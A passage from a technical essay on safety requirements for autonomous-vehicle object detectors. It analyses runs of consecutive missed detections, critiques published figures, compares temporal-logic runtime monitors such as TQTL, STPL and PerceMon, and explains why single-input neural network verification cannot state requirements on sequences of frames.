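| Perception | The lane tracker extrapolates for no more than 0.94 s |
| Detector | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames pass without a detection |
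| Network | Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall is above 0.910 and precision is above 0.995 |

The 94 frames match the 0.94 seconds at 100 frames a second, which would make the 143 frames 1.43 seconds. The 0.94 seconds may come from the car's sideways motion, because a car takes that long to move 0.66 metres sideways if it accelerates at 3 m/s² for half the time and decelerates at the same rate for the other half.

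Shahbeigi and colleagues classify errors by how they persist. The requirements should allow occasional errors by the network. Semi-systematic errors persist because successive images are correlated. Systematic errors come from specific inputs, blind spots or gaps in the dataset, and can be certain to recur until somebody fixes the cause. No probability calculation covers systematic errors, so developers must eliminate them. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, the safety process has to start again. The classification is sensible, but the case study's figures don't apply it consistently.

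**The limit of 0.798.** To keep runs below 94 frames, they allow the detector to return nothing in up to 79.8% of frames, including those that contain no marking. Their target for the cumulative failure probability is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and

(6 × 10⁻¹⁰)^(1/94) = 0.798.

The limit therefore follows from independence, which they had just said does not hold for semi-systematic errors.

It also has an absurd consequence. At ten frames a second, 0.94 seconds contains nine whole frames, so the allowed failure rate per frame is the ninth root of the same target, or 0.094. A camera ten times faster would raise that rate from about 9% to about 80%, although the extra images are almost copies of one another.

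The safety target itself hardly matters, because a 94th root turns very different targets into similar limits. Making the target 10,000 times stricter lowers the limit only from 0.80 to 0.72. Persistence matters far more. Consider a detector that returns nothing in just 2.7% of frames, but whose gaps last one second on average. In the Markov model, it would begin a gap of at least 94 frames

360,000 × 0.027 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹³ = 38

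times an hour.

**The limit of 0.027.** For semi-systematic errors, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame. They report that the initial probability must be below 0.027 to keep the cumulative probability over 143 frames under the same target. Multiplying 143 growing probabilities reproduces this figure:

P¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so P = 0.027.

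But these factors are supposed to be probabilities, and they exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards. The last one is about 27. If the factors are capped at 1, the same equation gives a limit of about 0.24, so the apparently conservative result comes from using impossible probabilities.

A failure probability of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they chose 0.889 after balancing the 0.973 figure against safeguards elsewhere in the system and validation results, but they give no calculation for that step. An accuracy of 0.889 allows errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the limit they had just derived.

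The limits of 0.910 on recall and 0.995 on precision come from exploring combinations of errors that satisfy both 0.798 and 0.027. Those two constraints also allow a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.87, so the calculation must have used some further assumption. The final limits also don't guarantee that the original ones are met. If every image contains a marking, a network that only just meets the recall and precision requirements makes errors in 9.4% of frames, well above 2.7%.

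Position errors raise a similar problem. The network's mean squared error must be below "0.66 m", but a squared error has units of square metres. Even with the units corrected, an average does not limit how long the error can remain above 0.66 metres.

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations, which may explain some of these figures, to later work. But as the figures stand, a developer could meet every requirement on the network without limiting the length of a single run. The requirements on 94 and 143 consecutive frames are the ones worth testing directly.

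### Estimating runs from test data

To measure runs of misses, an evaluator has to take each object's identity from the ground truth rather than the tracker, because an object the detector never finds has no track and would be missing from the results. For each object, the evaluator records every run and its duration in seconds. If the recording ends or the object leaves the view during a run, the evaluator should record the observed duration as a minimum. Discarding such runs would remove many of the longest ones.

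The same data give the probability that one miss leads to another:

b = misses that another miss follows ÷ misses that any frame follows.

For Detector A from the opening example, which missed frames 5, 10, 15 and 20, b is 0 ÷ 3. For Detector B, which missed frames 9 to 12, it is 3 ÷ 4. The two detectors therefore differ in b even though they have the same recall. A few misses are far too little data to estimate b reliably.

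A single value of b is enough only if the probability of another miss stays the same as a run of misses gets longer. The evaluator can check this by calculating that probability separately after one miss, after two, and so on. For the persistent detector, it is always 90%. For a car that the mixed detector has missed in every frame since the car appeared, it is 20% after one frame, 77% after two and 98% after three, because each miss makes it more likely that the car is one of the invisible 1%. If the probability rises like this, a Markov chain fitted to short runs will underestimate how often long runs occur.

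Engineers who assess conventional software have developed similar methods. The model in *Modelling the effects of input correlation in iterative software* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1997) uses quantities usually available from testing. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, still found that much of the literature did not seriously address dependent failures. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat the probability of failure and the probability that one failure follows another as separate unknowns, and a low value of one is little evidence about the other.

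### Why 10,000 frames are not 10,000 tests

Dependence also makes the measured miss rate less certain. In the Markov model, the correlation between neighbouring frames is r = b − a, where a is the probability that a miss follows a hit. For the persistent detector, a is 0.007 and r is 0.893. A long recording of n frames then determines the miss rate only as precisely as

n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

independent frames would. For n = 10,000, that is about 570. The 99% margin of error grows from 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

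This would affect the stopped-car calculation even if its binomial formula were kept. If Salay and colleagues' 1,479 ordinary frames had been consecutive and as persistent as in this example, the upper bound on the miss rate would rise from 0.067 to about 0.115, which would raise the calculated probability of 14 misses from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻³.

Even the figure of 570 is too high for a recording that contains only a few cars. Ten thousand frames make up about 182 approaches of 55 frames each. If 1% of cars are invisible to the detector, a recording of 182 different cars has a 16% chance of including no invisible car. With only 20 different cars, the chance is 82%. More frames of the same cars, including those from a faster camera, do not help. To have a 95% chance of encountering at least one invisible car, the test needs 299 different cars.

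Errors within a drive are also dependent, because all the cars in it share the same weather, light and camera. Evaluators can account for this by resampling entire drives. They draw a new set of drives at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the run statistics. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on which drives were in the test. Three or four drives are too few for this method to estimate the uncertainty well, so evaluators would need to record more.

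Directly testing for rare runs takes far more data. If n independent approaches contain no dangerous run, the probability of one per approach is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming the bound of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ would therefore take about 260,000 approaches without a dangerous run. Assuming that errors are independent appears to give the same bound from 1,479 frames, but the assumption takes the place of the missing evidence.

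### Setting aside risk for objects the detector never finds

A designer who cannot measure the share of invisible objects can still include it in the calculation. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images in words, to recognise areas it should avoid, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. If each observation independently reveals such an area with probability m, the probability of missing it in k observations is (1 − m)ᵏ.

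They recognise that an area that is hard to detect now will probably be hard to detect at the next observation. They therefore reserve part of the permitted risk for situations in which the model cannot detect the danger at all, and use a cautious value of m for the rest. In their example, the robot may enter an unsafe area in at most 10% of its journeys, and a third of that allowance covers the undetectable situations.

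This resembles the mixed detector, with an explicit allowance for its invisible cars. The allowance is a choice, though, and someone still has to show that undetectable situations are no more common than it permits. In simulation, the robot avoided the danger in 28 of 30 runs (93.3%) designed to lead it into unsafe areas, which is consistent with the 90% guarantee. But the runs were six tasks repeated five times each, so they provide much less evidence about new situations than 30 different tasks would.

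## Writing the requirement in temporal logic

A requirement written in English can be ambiguous, as with the limit of one miss in five frames at the pedestrian crossing. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about observations over time, removes this ambiguity. A program called a monitor can then read the perception outputs and report when they violate the requirement.

### Always, next, eventually and until

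A temporal formula is true or false in each frame. For a string of hits and misses, H is true in frames where the detector finds the object, and M is true in frames where it doesn't. Formulas use the symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then) from ordinary logic, plus four operators that refer to later frames.

| Formula | Condition | Frames of HHMMH where it is true |
|---|---|---|
| ○M (next) | The next frame is a miss | 2 and 3 |
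| ◇M (eventually) | This frame or a later one is a miss | 1 to 4 |
| □H (always) | This frame and all later ones are hits | 5 |
| M U H (until) | A hit comes now or later, with only misses before it | 1 to 5 |

A sequence meets a requirement if the formula is true in its first frame. Most requirements therefore start with □, which extends them to every frame. On a string with only the letters M and H, M U H is equivalent to ◇H, because only misses can precede the first hit. "Until" becomes useful when frames carry more information, as in "the object is a cyclist until it leaves the view".

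A ban on three misses in a row is

□¬(M ∧ ○M ∧ ○○M).

The last frame of a recording has no next frame, so ○M is false there, and a run of two misses at the end does not violate the ban. The formula □(M → ○H) seems to ban only two misses in a row, but it also rejects HHHHM, because no hit follows the final miss. For such cases, Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a "weak next" operator, which is true in the last frame.

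A limit of one miss in any five frames means that no two of the five may both be misses. Five frames contain ten pairs, and each needs a clause (○² stands for ○○, and so on):

□( ¬(M ∧ ○M) ∧ ¬(M ∧ ○²M) ∧ ¬(M ∧ ○³M) ∧ ¬(M ∧ ○⁴M)

∧ ¬(○M ∧ ○²M) ∧ ¬(○M ∧ ○³M) ∧ ¬(○M ∧ ○⁴M)

∧ ¬(○²M ∧ ○³M) ∧ ¬(○²M ∧ ○⁴M)

∧ ¬(○³M ∧ ○⁴M) ).

The four clauses in the top row are enough because □ applies them in every frame. The third and fourth frames of one window are therefore also the first and second frames of the window that starts two frames later.

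For larger counts, listing sets of frames is hopeless. A limit of 13 misses in the 55 frames of the stopped-car approach would need more than four trillion clauses, one for each set of 14 frames. Nesting the operators takes only 14 letters:

¬◇(M ∧ ○◇(M ∧ ○◇(M ∧ …))).

Each ○◇ looks for another miss in a later frame, and the formula is false if there is a 14th.

### When the number of objects changes

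Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a common language for requirements on vehicles and other controlled machines, adds limits in seconds. In the definition that *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) gives, φ U[a,b] ψ means that φ stays true at least until a moment between a and b seconds from now at which ψ becomes true. "Eventually" and "always" get time limits in the same way. For the stopped-car vehicle without a tracker, an engineer could write

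□◇[0, 0.48]H,

which requires a hit within 0.48 seconds of every frame. At ten frames a second this allows four misses in a row, and at 20 it allows nine, without any change to the formula. (A monitor still needs a rule for the last half-second of a recording, where the next hit may lie beyond the end.)

STL works on a fixed number of signals, such as speed and distance. A detector's output is a list of objects whose length changes from frame to frame. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) point out in *PerceMon* that engineers can create signals for a fixed number of objects but cannot build an STL monitor that handles arbitrarily many. STL also cannot compare an object in one frame with an object in another.

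Suppose one signal holds the class of the first object in the list, and the requirement is that this class must not change. If a pedestrian enters the list above a car, the first class changes from "car" to "pedestrian", although the detector has made no error. For a finished recording, an engineer could create a separate signal for each object that appears, but would have to write a new formula for each recording. This would not work on the road, where nobody knows in advance which objects will appear.

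Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), published in 2018, solves this with two additions. Arizona State University's patent text on the method, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, describes both. The first is a pair of quantifiers over the objects in the current frame, where ∀id means "for every object" and ∃id means "for at least one object". The second is a freeze operator, written as x followed by a dot, which stores the current time as x so that a later part of the formula can refer to it.

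Frozen variables are useful even for a string of hits and misses. Let F be the number of the current frame, so that F − x is the number of frames since x. At most two misses in any five frames is then

□x.¬(M ∧ ○◇(M ∧ ○◇(M ∧ F − x ≤ 4))).

The formula is violated if a third miss occurs within four frames of the first. A time limit on each "eventually" operator could bound only the gap between consecutive misses.

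Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give an example with objects. If the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it must still report that object as a cyclist, with a confidence above 0.6, throughout the next five frames:

□∀id@x.((C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → □y.(x ≤ y ≤ x + 5 → (C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6))).

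Here ∀id@x ranges over the objects and fixes x as the current frame, C(y, id) is the object's class in frame y, and P(y, id) is the detector's confidence. The detector SqueezeDet violated the requirement on a KITTI recording because it reported no cyclist in frames 84 and 85.

A relaxed version also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. The same recording meets this version, but that is no reason to prefer it. Whether the relaxation is safe depends on the planner. A cyclist usually moves faster than a pedestrian, so a planner that uses the class to predict motion might need the stricter version.

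TQTL can also return a number instead of true or false, which is positive when the formula is satisfied. For example, a confidence of 0.65 against a limit of 0.6 might score 0.05. An engineer can see from this how narrowly a detector passed, although comparing classes gives no such margin.

### A class within one second, symbol by symbol

Hekmatnejad and colleagues published Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), an extension of TQTL, in 2022. One of their formulas, which has four parts, requires that a new object receive a class within one second and then keep it until the object disappears.

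The prefix □∀Id₁@x applies the rest of the formula to every object in every frame. It stores the object's identifier as Id₁ and the frame as x.

**Two cases.** The class number is 0 if the object has no class yet, and positive otherwise. The whole formula is

□∀Id₁@x.((C(Id₁) = 0 → A) ∧ (C(Id₁) > 0 → B)).

**An object without a class.** With τ for the current time,

A = ◇(τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≥ 1 ∧ □∃Id₂.(Id₂ = Id₁ ∧ C(Id₂) > 0)).

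The object must have a class in some later frame, no more than a second after x, and in every frame from then on. The second variable is necessary because Id₁ refers to the object as it was in frame x, while Id₂ refers to the same object in the current frame.

**An object with a class.**

B = □∀Id₃.((F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₃ = Id₁) → C(Id₃) = C(Id₁)).

Whenever a later frame contains the same object, its class must be the one it had in frame x.

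Part A is stricter than the English requirement. The expression □∃Id₂ requires the object to be present in every later frame, so an object that receives its class promptly and then drives out of view violates the formula. Replacing the expression with □∀Id₂.(Id₂ = Id₁ → C(Id₂) > 0) would fix this, because that condition applies only to frames where the object is present.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues evaluated the formula on six KITTI frames that SqueezeDet had processed. They assumed 25 frames a second and assigned the identifiers by hand, with some mistakes of the kind a tracker makes.

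| Identifier | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car | car | car | car | car | car | meets |
| 2 | cyclist | cyclist | pedestrian | cyclist | pedestrian | cyclist | fails |
| 3 | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | – | pedestrian | meets |
| 4 | pedestrian | – | – | car | – | – | fails |
| 5 | – | – | – | pedestrian | – | – | meets |

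Every object has a class from the start, so only part B applies. For identifier 2, the monitor freezes frame 0 and stores the class "cyclist". The class is the same in frame 1 but changes to "pedestrian" in frame 2, which makes B, and therefore the whole formula, false. Hekmatnejad and colleagues name only this violation, but identifier 4 also violates the formula, because its class changes from pedestrian to car.

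### Regions and overlap

In frame 0, the box with identifier 3 extends from 522 to 632 pixels from the left edge of the image. One twenty-fifth of a second later, it extends from 877 to 972. No pedestrian moves that fast, so the identifier must have passed from one person to another. The formula for stable classes is still satisfied because both people were classified as pedestrians.

Identifier 2 has a similar problem. Its box in frame 2 is 213 pixels wide, close to the cyclist's width in frames 1 and 3, so the detector labeled the cyclist a pedestrian there. In frame 4 the box is only 107 pixels wide and closely matches the box of the nearby pedestrian in frames 3 and 5. The detector had probably missed the cyclist, and the identifier had moved to the pedestrian. The monitor would report a change of class, although the errors were a missed detection and a swapped identity.

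TQTL cannot express overlap between boxes. STPL can, because it treats each box as a region, σ(id), and provides intersection (⊓), union (⊔) and area. For an object Id₁ that first appears in frame x, and the same object Id₂ in each of the next three frames, one of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' formulas requires that

Area(σ(Id₁) ⊓ σ(Id₂)) ≥ 0.1 × Area(σ(Id₂)).

The old and new boxes must overlap by at least a tenth of the new box's area. For identifier 3 in frames 0 and 1 the overlap is zero, so the six frames violate the formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that the frames satisfy it. The frames do satisfy their English wording, which concerns only cars, but the formula quantifies over all objects.

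PerceMon is a monitoring tool for a closely related extension of TQTL, Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL). One of its two example requirements is that an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. Its central part reads

∃id₂.(id₁ = id₂ → overlap).

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so any object in the previous frame whose identifier differs from id₁ satisfies this formula. As printed, the requirement can fail only if the previous frame contains no such object. Replacing → with ∧ would require an overlapping box, but the requirement would then also fail for objects that have just appeared.

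Mistakes like this are hard to notice because a system can satisfy a formula that is too weak while violating the intended requirement. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe STPL formulas as complex even for experts and mention PyFoReL, a Python-like language that makes them easier to write. Engineers can also test each formula on short invented sequences, including some that should violate it.

### Identifiers from the system under test

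Any formula that follows an object relies on the identifiers in the data. On the road, the tracker supplies these identifiers, and it is part of the system the monitor is supposed to check. Researchers at Arizona State University call unique identifiers a necessary assumption, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume them for most of their requirements.

A poor tracker can make the results look better. If it started a new track each time the detector changed the cyclist's class, each track would have a single class throughout, and the formula for stable classes would be true. Engineers need a separate requirement on the tracks to detect this. Another of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' formulas requires a new object to be present in the next two frames, if those frames fall within a second. The six frames violate it because identifier 4 appears in frame 0 but is missing from frame 1.

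They also suggest doing without identifiers by treating two boxes in different frames as the same object if they overlap and have the same class. This cannot work for the requirement on stable classes, because if a box's class changed from cyclist to pedestrian, the monitor would never compare it with the earlier box. Nor can the monitor rely on overlap alone. In frame 0 one pedestrian's box lies entirely inside the cyclist's, so the monitor would treat the two as the same object.

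In the laboratory, evaluators can take the identifiers from labelled data, which removes the dependence on the tracker.

### Consistency without ground truth

The symbol M in the first formulas hides a comparison with the ground truth. STPL can make this explicit if the data contain both labelled and detected boxes, a combination that Hekmatnejad and colleagues allow but do not use in their examples. Let g range over labelled objects and d over detections. A miss is then

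Miss(g) = Present(g) ∧ ¬∃d.(Area(σ(g) ⊓ σ(d)) ≥ 0.5 × Area(σ(g) ⊔ σ(d))),

which uses the familiar threshold of 0.5 for intersection over union. The ban on three misses in a row becomes

□∀g.¬(Miss(g) ∧ ○Miss(g) ∧ ○○Miss(g)).

The formula does not limit each box to one object, so a single box could count as a detection of two people who stand close together.

Requirements that an object's class stay stable or that its movement be smooth need no labels, because they compare the system's outputs only with one another. They can therefore be checked on unlabelled recordings and on the road. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues propose TQTL as a quality measure for cases without labels and use it to compare SqueezeDet with another detector, YOLO.

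If the identifiers are right, a violation is good evidence of an error, since a car does not turn into a pedestrian, though the monitor may not be able to identify which frame is wrong. The absence of violations is much weaker evidence that the perception is correct. In the Tempe crash, the changing classes would have violated the formula for stable classes. A system that had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle in every frame would have satisfied the formula and still predicted the wrong path.

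In the extreme case, a detector that returns an empty list in every frame satisfies all of these consistency formulas, because each begins with "for every object" and is therefore true when there are no objects. For the same reason, checking them does not reveal the invisible cars that account for most of the risk in the mixed-detector example.

PerceMon's other requirement is that an object with a confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, must also have been present in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. The monitor checks this only for objects in the current frame, so if the detector loses a pedestrian, the formula stays true until the pedestrian returns. The monitor then reports one violation, whether the gap lasted one frame or 14. If the pedestrian never returns, it reports none. It would also report a violation if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked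 van and the detector found them at once.

Checking forward in time works better for catching lost objects. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require that if an object detected with high confidence disappears when it is not near the edge of the image, another object's box must overlap it, which would explain the disappearance. This rule would flag the lost pedestrian one frame later.

### What monitoring costs

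Monitoring arbitrary STPL formulas is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. The frozen variables that STPL takes from an older language, Timed Propositional Temporal Logic (TPTL), are enough to make monitoring this hard.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify an easier class of formulas, in which no time or object variable appears inside the scope of another freeze operator. The formula for stable classes belongs to it, because it freezes only one frame. Without regions, the monitoring time for these formulas is at most proportional to

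(objects per frame)^(object variables) × frozen variables × formula length × (frames)².

The computation needed to check a requirement is polynomial in the length of the recording, but each extra nested object variable multiplies it by the number of objects. Using regions adds a further factor that depends on image resolution and on how the program stores the regions.

They measured the cost on recordings from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset with up to 24 objects per frame, using a laptop processor.

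| Requirement | Nested object variables | 25 frames | 100 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every box stays inside a given region | 1 | 0.002 s | 0.005 s | 0.008 s |
| At some point, an object moves to the right | 2 | 0.13 s | 2.8 s | 11.3 s |
| No box ever moves, with boxes compared in pairs | 2 | 1.3 s | 16.3 s | 63.5 s |
| No box ever moves, with union and intersection over time | 1 | 0.006 s | 0.12 s | 0.18 s |
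| An object that vanishes must be hidden by another | 3 | 2.2 s | 16.1 s | 46.9 s |

The third and fourth rows express the same requirement. The slower formula compares each box with every later box of the same object. The faster one checks that the union of all the object's boxes equals their intersection, which is true only if the box never changes. On 200 frames it is about 360 times faster, so choosing a better formula may speed up checking more than using a faster computer.

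For the requirement in the last row, they also varied the number of objects in 25 frames. Going from 5 objects to 40 raised the time from 0.06 to 20 seconds. This is about a 330-fold increase, somewhat less than the 512-fold increase expected from three nested variables.

At ten frames a second, 200 frames last 20 seconds, so the slowest formula takes three times as long to check as the recording lasts. If checking time grew quadratically, a one-hour recording would take about 24 days to check. Evaluators can avoid this by splitting recordings into encounters or writing requirements that concern only a few neighbouring frames.

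PerceMon takes the second approach. It keeps only as many past and future frames as the formula needs, and evaluates the formula once per frame. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured 7 microseconds per frame with an average of two objects and about half a millisecond with ten, far below the tenth of a second between frames. But going from five objects to ten made the two requirements 39 and 27 times slower to evaluate, when a formula with two object variables should be only about four times slower. The evaluation time for a crowded street is therefore hard to predict from these figures.

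On the road, a monitor also has to reach a verdict without knowing the future. It can never show that "the object eventually receives a class" is false while the object remains in view, because the object might still receive one. If the requirement is "the object receives a class within one second", the monitor can report a violation once that second has passed without a class. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), which identifies the parts of TPTL that a monitor can handle, accordingly singles out "until" formulas whose second part has an upper time limit.

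### What monitoring found

Hekmatnejad and colleagues' most concrete findings came from treating KITTI's human-made labels as if they were the output of a perception system. They checked the cars marked "largely occluded" with the formula for hidden objects and found inconsistent labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. One recording of 390 images contained three inconsistent labels, each on a car that was marked "partly occluded" in the previous frame. The check took less than two seconds.

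These errors affect requirements on detectors too. An evaluator who ignores misses of largely hidden cars would wrongly excuse the detector in frames with these errors, and a run of misses could look shorter than it was. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show a car in nuScenes that is unlabeled in one frame, where no lidar points fell on it, but labeled in the next. Their requirement that an oncoming car must also exist in the previous frame detects the missing label.

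Balakrishnan and colleagues tested PerceMon in the driving simulator CARLA, with YOLO as the detector and DeepSORT as the tracker. They chose two scenes to provoke common failures of perception. In one, a cyclist crosses a badly lit road after sunset, and in the other, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. They added between one and ten passive vehicles to vary the number of objects. They report only computing times, not the number of violations, so the experiment shows that the monitor is fast enough in small scenes but doesn't show how often it would catch a dangerous failure or raise a false alarm.

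### Ninety-nine per cent of encounters

TQTL and STPL formulas apply to one sequence at a time, and a formula that starts with □ is false if there is a single violation. Neither logic has an operator for "in 99% of encounters". SMIRK's requirement on 99% of five-frame windows therefore needs a formula for one window and a count of the windows that satisfy it, which an evaluator has to make outside the logic. The evaluator must also decide whether to count windows, encounters or pedestrians, and how far the results apply to new drives. TQTL's numerical score cannot replace the count, because a score of 0.05 is a margin in one recording and does not measure how often the requirement holds.

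*Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* calculates the probability that a vehicle meets a formal safety requirement. It combines an abstract model of the vehicle and its surroundings with confusion matrices, which are tables of how often a detector assigns each label to each kind of object. But like recall, a confusion matrix does not depend on the order of the frames, so the model needs a separate assumption about errors in consecutive frames.

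The logic also does not supply the limits in a formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' limit of one second and PerceMon's limit of 30% overlap are illustrations, and neither was calculated from what a vehicle can tolerate.

### Monitors that look inside the network

Two monitors from 2026 do not use the list of objects. *TRIM* (2026) addresses objects that a lidar detector has missed, which consistency formulas cannot check. It summarises the activity in several layers of the detector's network at each frame, and a second network uses the sequence of summaries to predict whether the detector has missed an object. The warning requires no labels during operation. But the second network is also learned, so it needs its own error rate, measured on data where its misses may coincide with the detector's.

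*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps the temporal operators but applies them to statements about embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent what its sensors record. Nobody has to translate each image into objects and classes first. In tests on robots that handle objects, the monitor's verdicts agreed closely with the ground truth. This approach might suit end-to-end driving systems, which have no list of detections to check. However, an engineer would still have to establish that a region of the embedding space corresponds to "a pedestrian is in the road", which a labelled box shows directly.

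## Why single-input verification cannot state the requirement

A monitor can only check sequences that have occurred. Verification tools for neural networks can prove that a condition holds for every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has recorded. But they check the output for one input at a time, and a limit on consecutive misses depends on several outputs together.

### The standard query

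Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the verification problem for a network f, a set of inputs X and a condition ψ on the output. The tool has to decide whether

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true.

In practice, it searches for a counterexample, an input in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. Showing that none exists proves the property.

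The field's oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid another one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes its input as five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft. One property is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict. Here X is a range for each measurement. For a camera detector, X is usually the set of images made by changing each pixel of one labelled image by at most a small amount, and ψ requires the detector to report the object.

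Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Verifying these networks is NP-complete, and a tool that always gives an answer may need time exponential in the number of units. Faster methods calculate a range for each layer's outputs from the ranges in the layer before, but these ranges can be too wide. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds them. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that stores only the separate ranges of y₁ and y₂ computes a range of −4 to 4. If the property is that the sum never exceeds 3, the method must return "unknown", although the property is true.

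### Recombining acceptable sequences

Over two frames, a ban on consecutive misses allows a hit then a miss (HM) and a miss then a hit (MH), but not two misses (MM). No condition that checks each frame separately can have the same effect, even if it differs between the first frame and the second. To allow HM, it must accept a miss in the second frame, and to allow MH, it must accept a miss in the first, so it also accepts MM.

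The argument also applies to networks, which are what a verification tool checks. Let x₂ be an image that can follow x₁. One network misses only x₁ and another misses only x₂, so neither ever misses twice in a row, and a single-input query equivalent to the ban on consecutive misses must pass both. Now take a third network that gives the second network's output on x₂ and the first network's output on every other image. It also passes, because the query checks each image separately and has already accepted each of these outputs for its image. But the third network misses twice in a row when x₂ follows x₁. It still passes if the query sets a different condition for each image, or if several single-input queries must all hold.

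The same problem arises with longer limits. A 14-frame string whose only hit is the first frame satisfies a ban on 14 consecutive misses, and so does one whose only hit is the last frame. But the first 13 frames of the second string followed by the last frame of the first give 14 consecutive misses.

A specification can contain a temporal symbol without being a statement about time. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) write □ ("always") in front of the requirement that a network should steer left on left-turn images. The tool checks the smallest and largest steering values over a set of such images, so □ means "for every image in the set".

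A single-input proof can still imply the sequence requirement, because if the detector finds the object in every image in X, no sequence of those images contains a miss. But one missed image in X makes this proof impossible, even if the vehicle could tolerate 13 misses in a row. PointPillars missed the car ahead in about 5% of the ordinary frames in the stopped-car study, so the single-input property is false for that detector on any set that includes those frames.

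### If any image can follow any other

A natural repair is to put k images into the query:

for all x₁, …, x_k in X, the detector finds the object in at least one of them.

This statement about sequences is no weaker than the per-frame one. If the detector misses a single image x* in X, the sequence x*, x*, …, x* contains k misses and violates the requirement. The requirement therefore holds only if the detector misses nothing in X, whether k is 2 or 14. Repeating x* also violates a requirement that allows m misses in a window of n frames, for any m smaller than n.

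The tolerance has a meaning only once the input set specifies which images can follow which. Write T(x, x′) if x′ can be the next frame after x. The requirement is then:

for all x₁, …, x_k in X such that T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) holds for each i from 1 to k − 1, the detector finds the object in at least one of them.

This is weaker than the per-frame requirement only if T rules out long runs of missed images. Physics does not always rule them out, since a car waiting behind another at a red light receives almost the same image for a minute.

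### A detector with one number as its input

Suppose the input is just the distance x to the car ahead, between 10 and 60 metres, and the network computes the score

s(x) = ReLU(x − 27.5) + ReLU(27.5 − x).

The detector's score is the absolute difference between x, the car's distance in metres, and 27.5. If the detector reports the car when the score is at least 0.5, it misses the car between 27 and 28 metres. The single-input query therefore fails, with x = 27.5 as a counterexample.

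For k = 2, the sequence requirement holds exactly when no admissible step both starts and ends inside the missed region. Suppose the distance can change by at most d per frame. A step of zero is then admissible, so the distance can stay at 27.5, inside the missed region, for both frames. This violates the requirement however small d is.

A lower limit on the closing speed can rule out two successive misses. If the distance shrinks at 10 to 11.1 m/s, then at ten frames a second it shrinks by 1 to 1.11 metres between frames. The detector misses only at distances strictly between 27 and 28 metres, and any two such distances differ by less than 1 metre. Two successive frames therefore cannot both be misses, so the requirement holds even though the detector has a blind spot.

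The upper limit matters when there are several blind spots. If the detector also misses the car between 24 and 25 metres, a step of at most 1.11 metres cannot cross the two-metre gap between the two blind spots. At 25 m/s, a single step can take the car from 27.2 to 24.7 metres, and the detector misses it in both frames.

More generally, if each frame brings the car at least c metres closer, a blind spot w metres wide can cause at most w/c misses in a row, rounded up.

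| Closing speed | Distance per frame | Longest run in a 1 m blind spot | Longest run in a 5 m blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 m/s | 1.11 m | 1 | 5 |
| 5 m/s | 0.5 m | 2 | 10 |
| 2 m/s | 0.2 m | 5 | 25 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m | 20 | 100 |
| 0 m/s | 0 m | unlimited | unlimited |

Braking alone can change whether a car meets the requirement. A car that approaches at a constant 40 km/h satisfies the ban on two consecutive misses. In the stopped-car case, the braking car passes the 28-metre point at 9.8 m/s and covers only 0.97 metres before the next frame, so both frames can fall inside the blind spot and break the ban. At a steady following distance of 27.5 metres, the requirement fails for every value of k.

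### Which camera images can follow which

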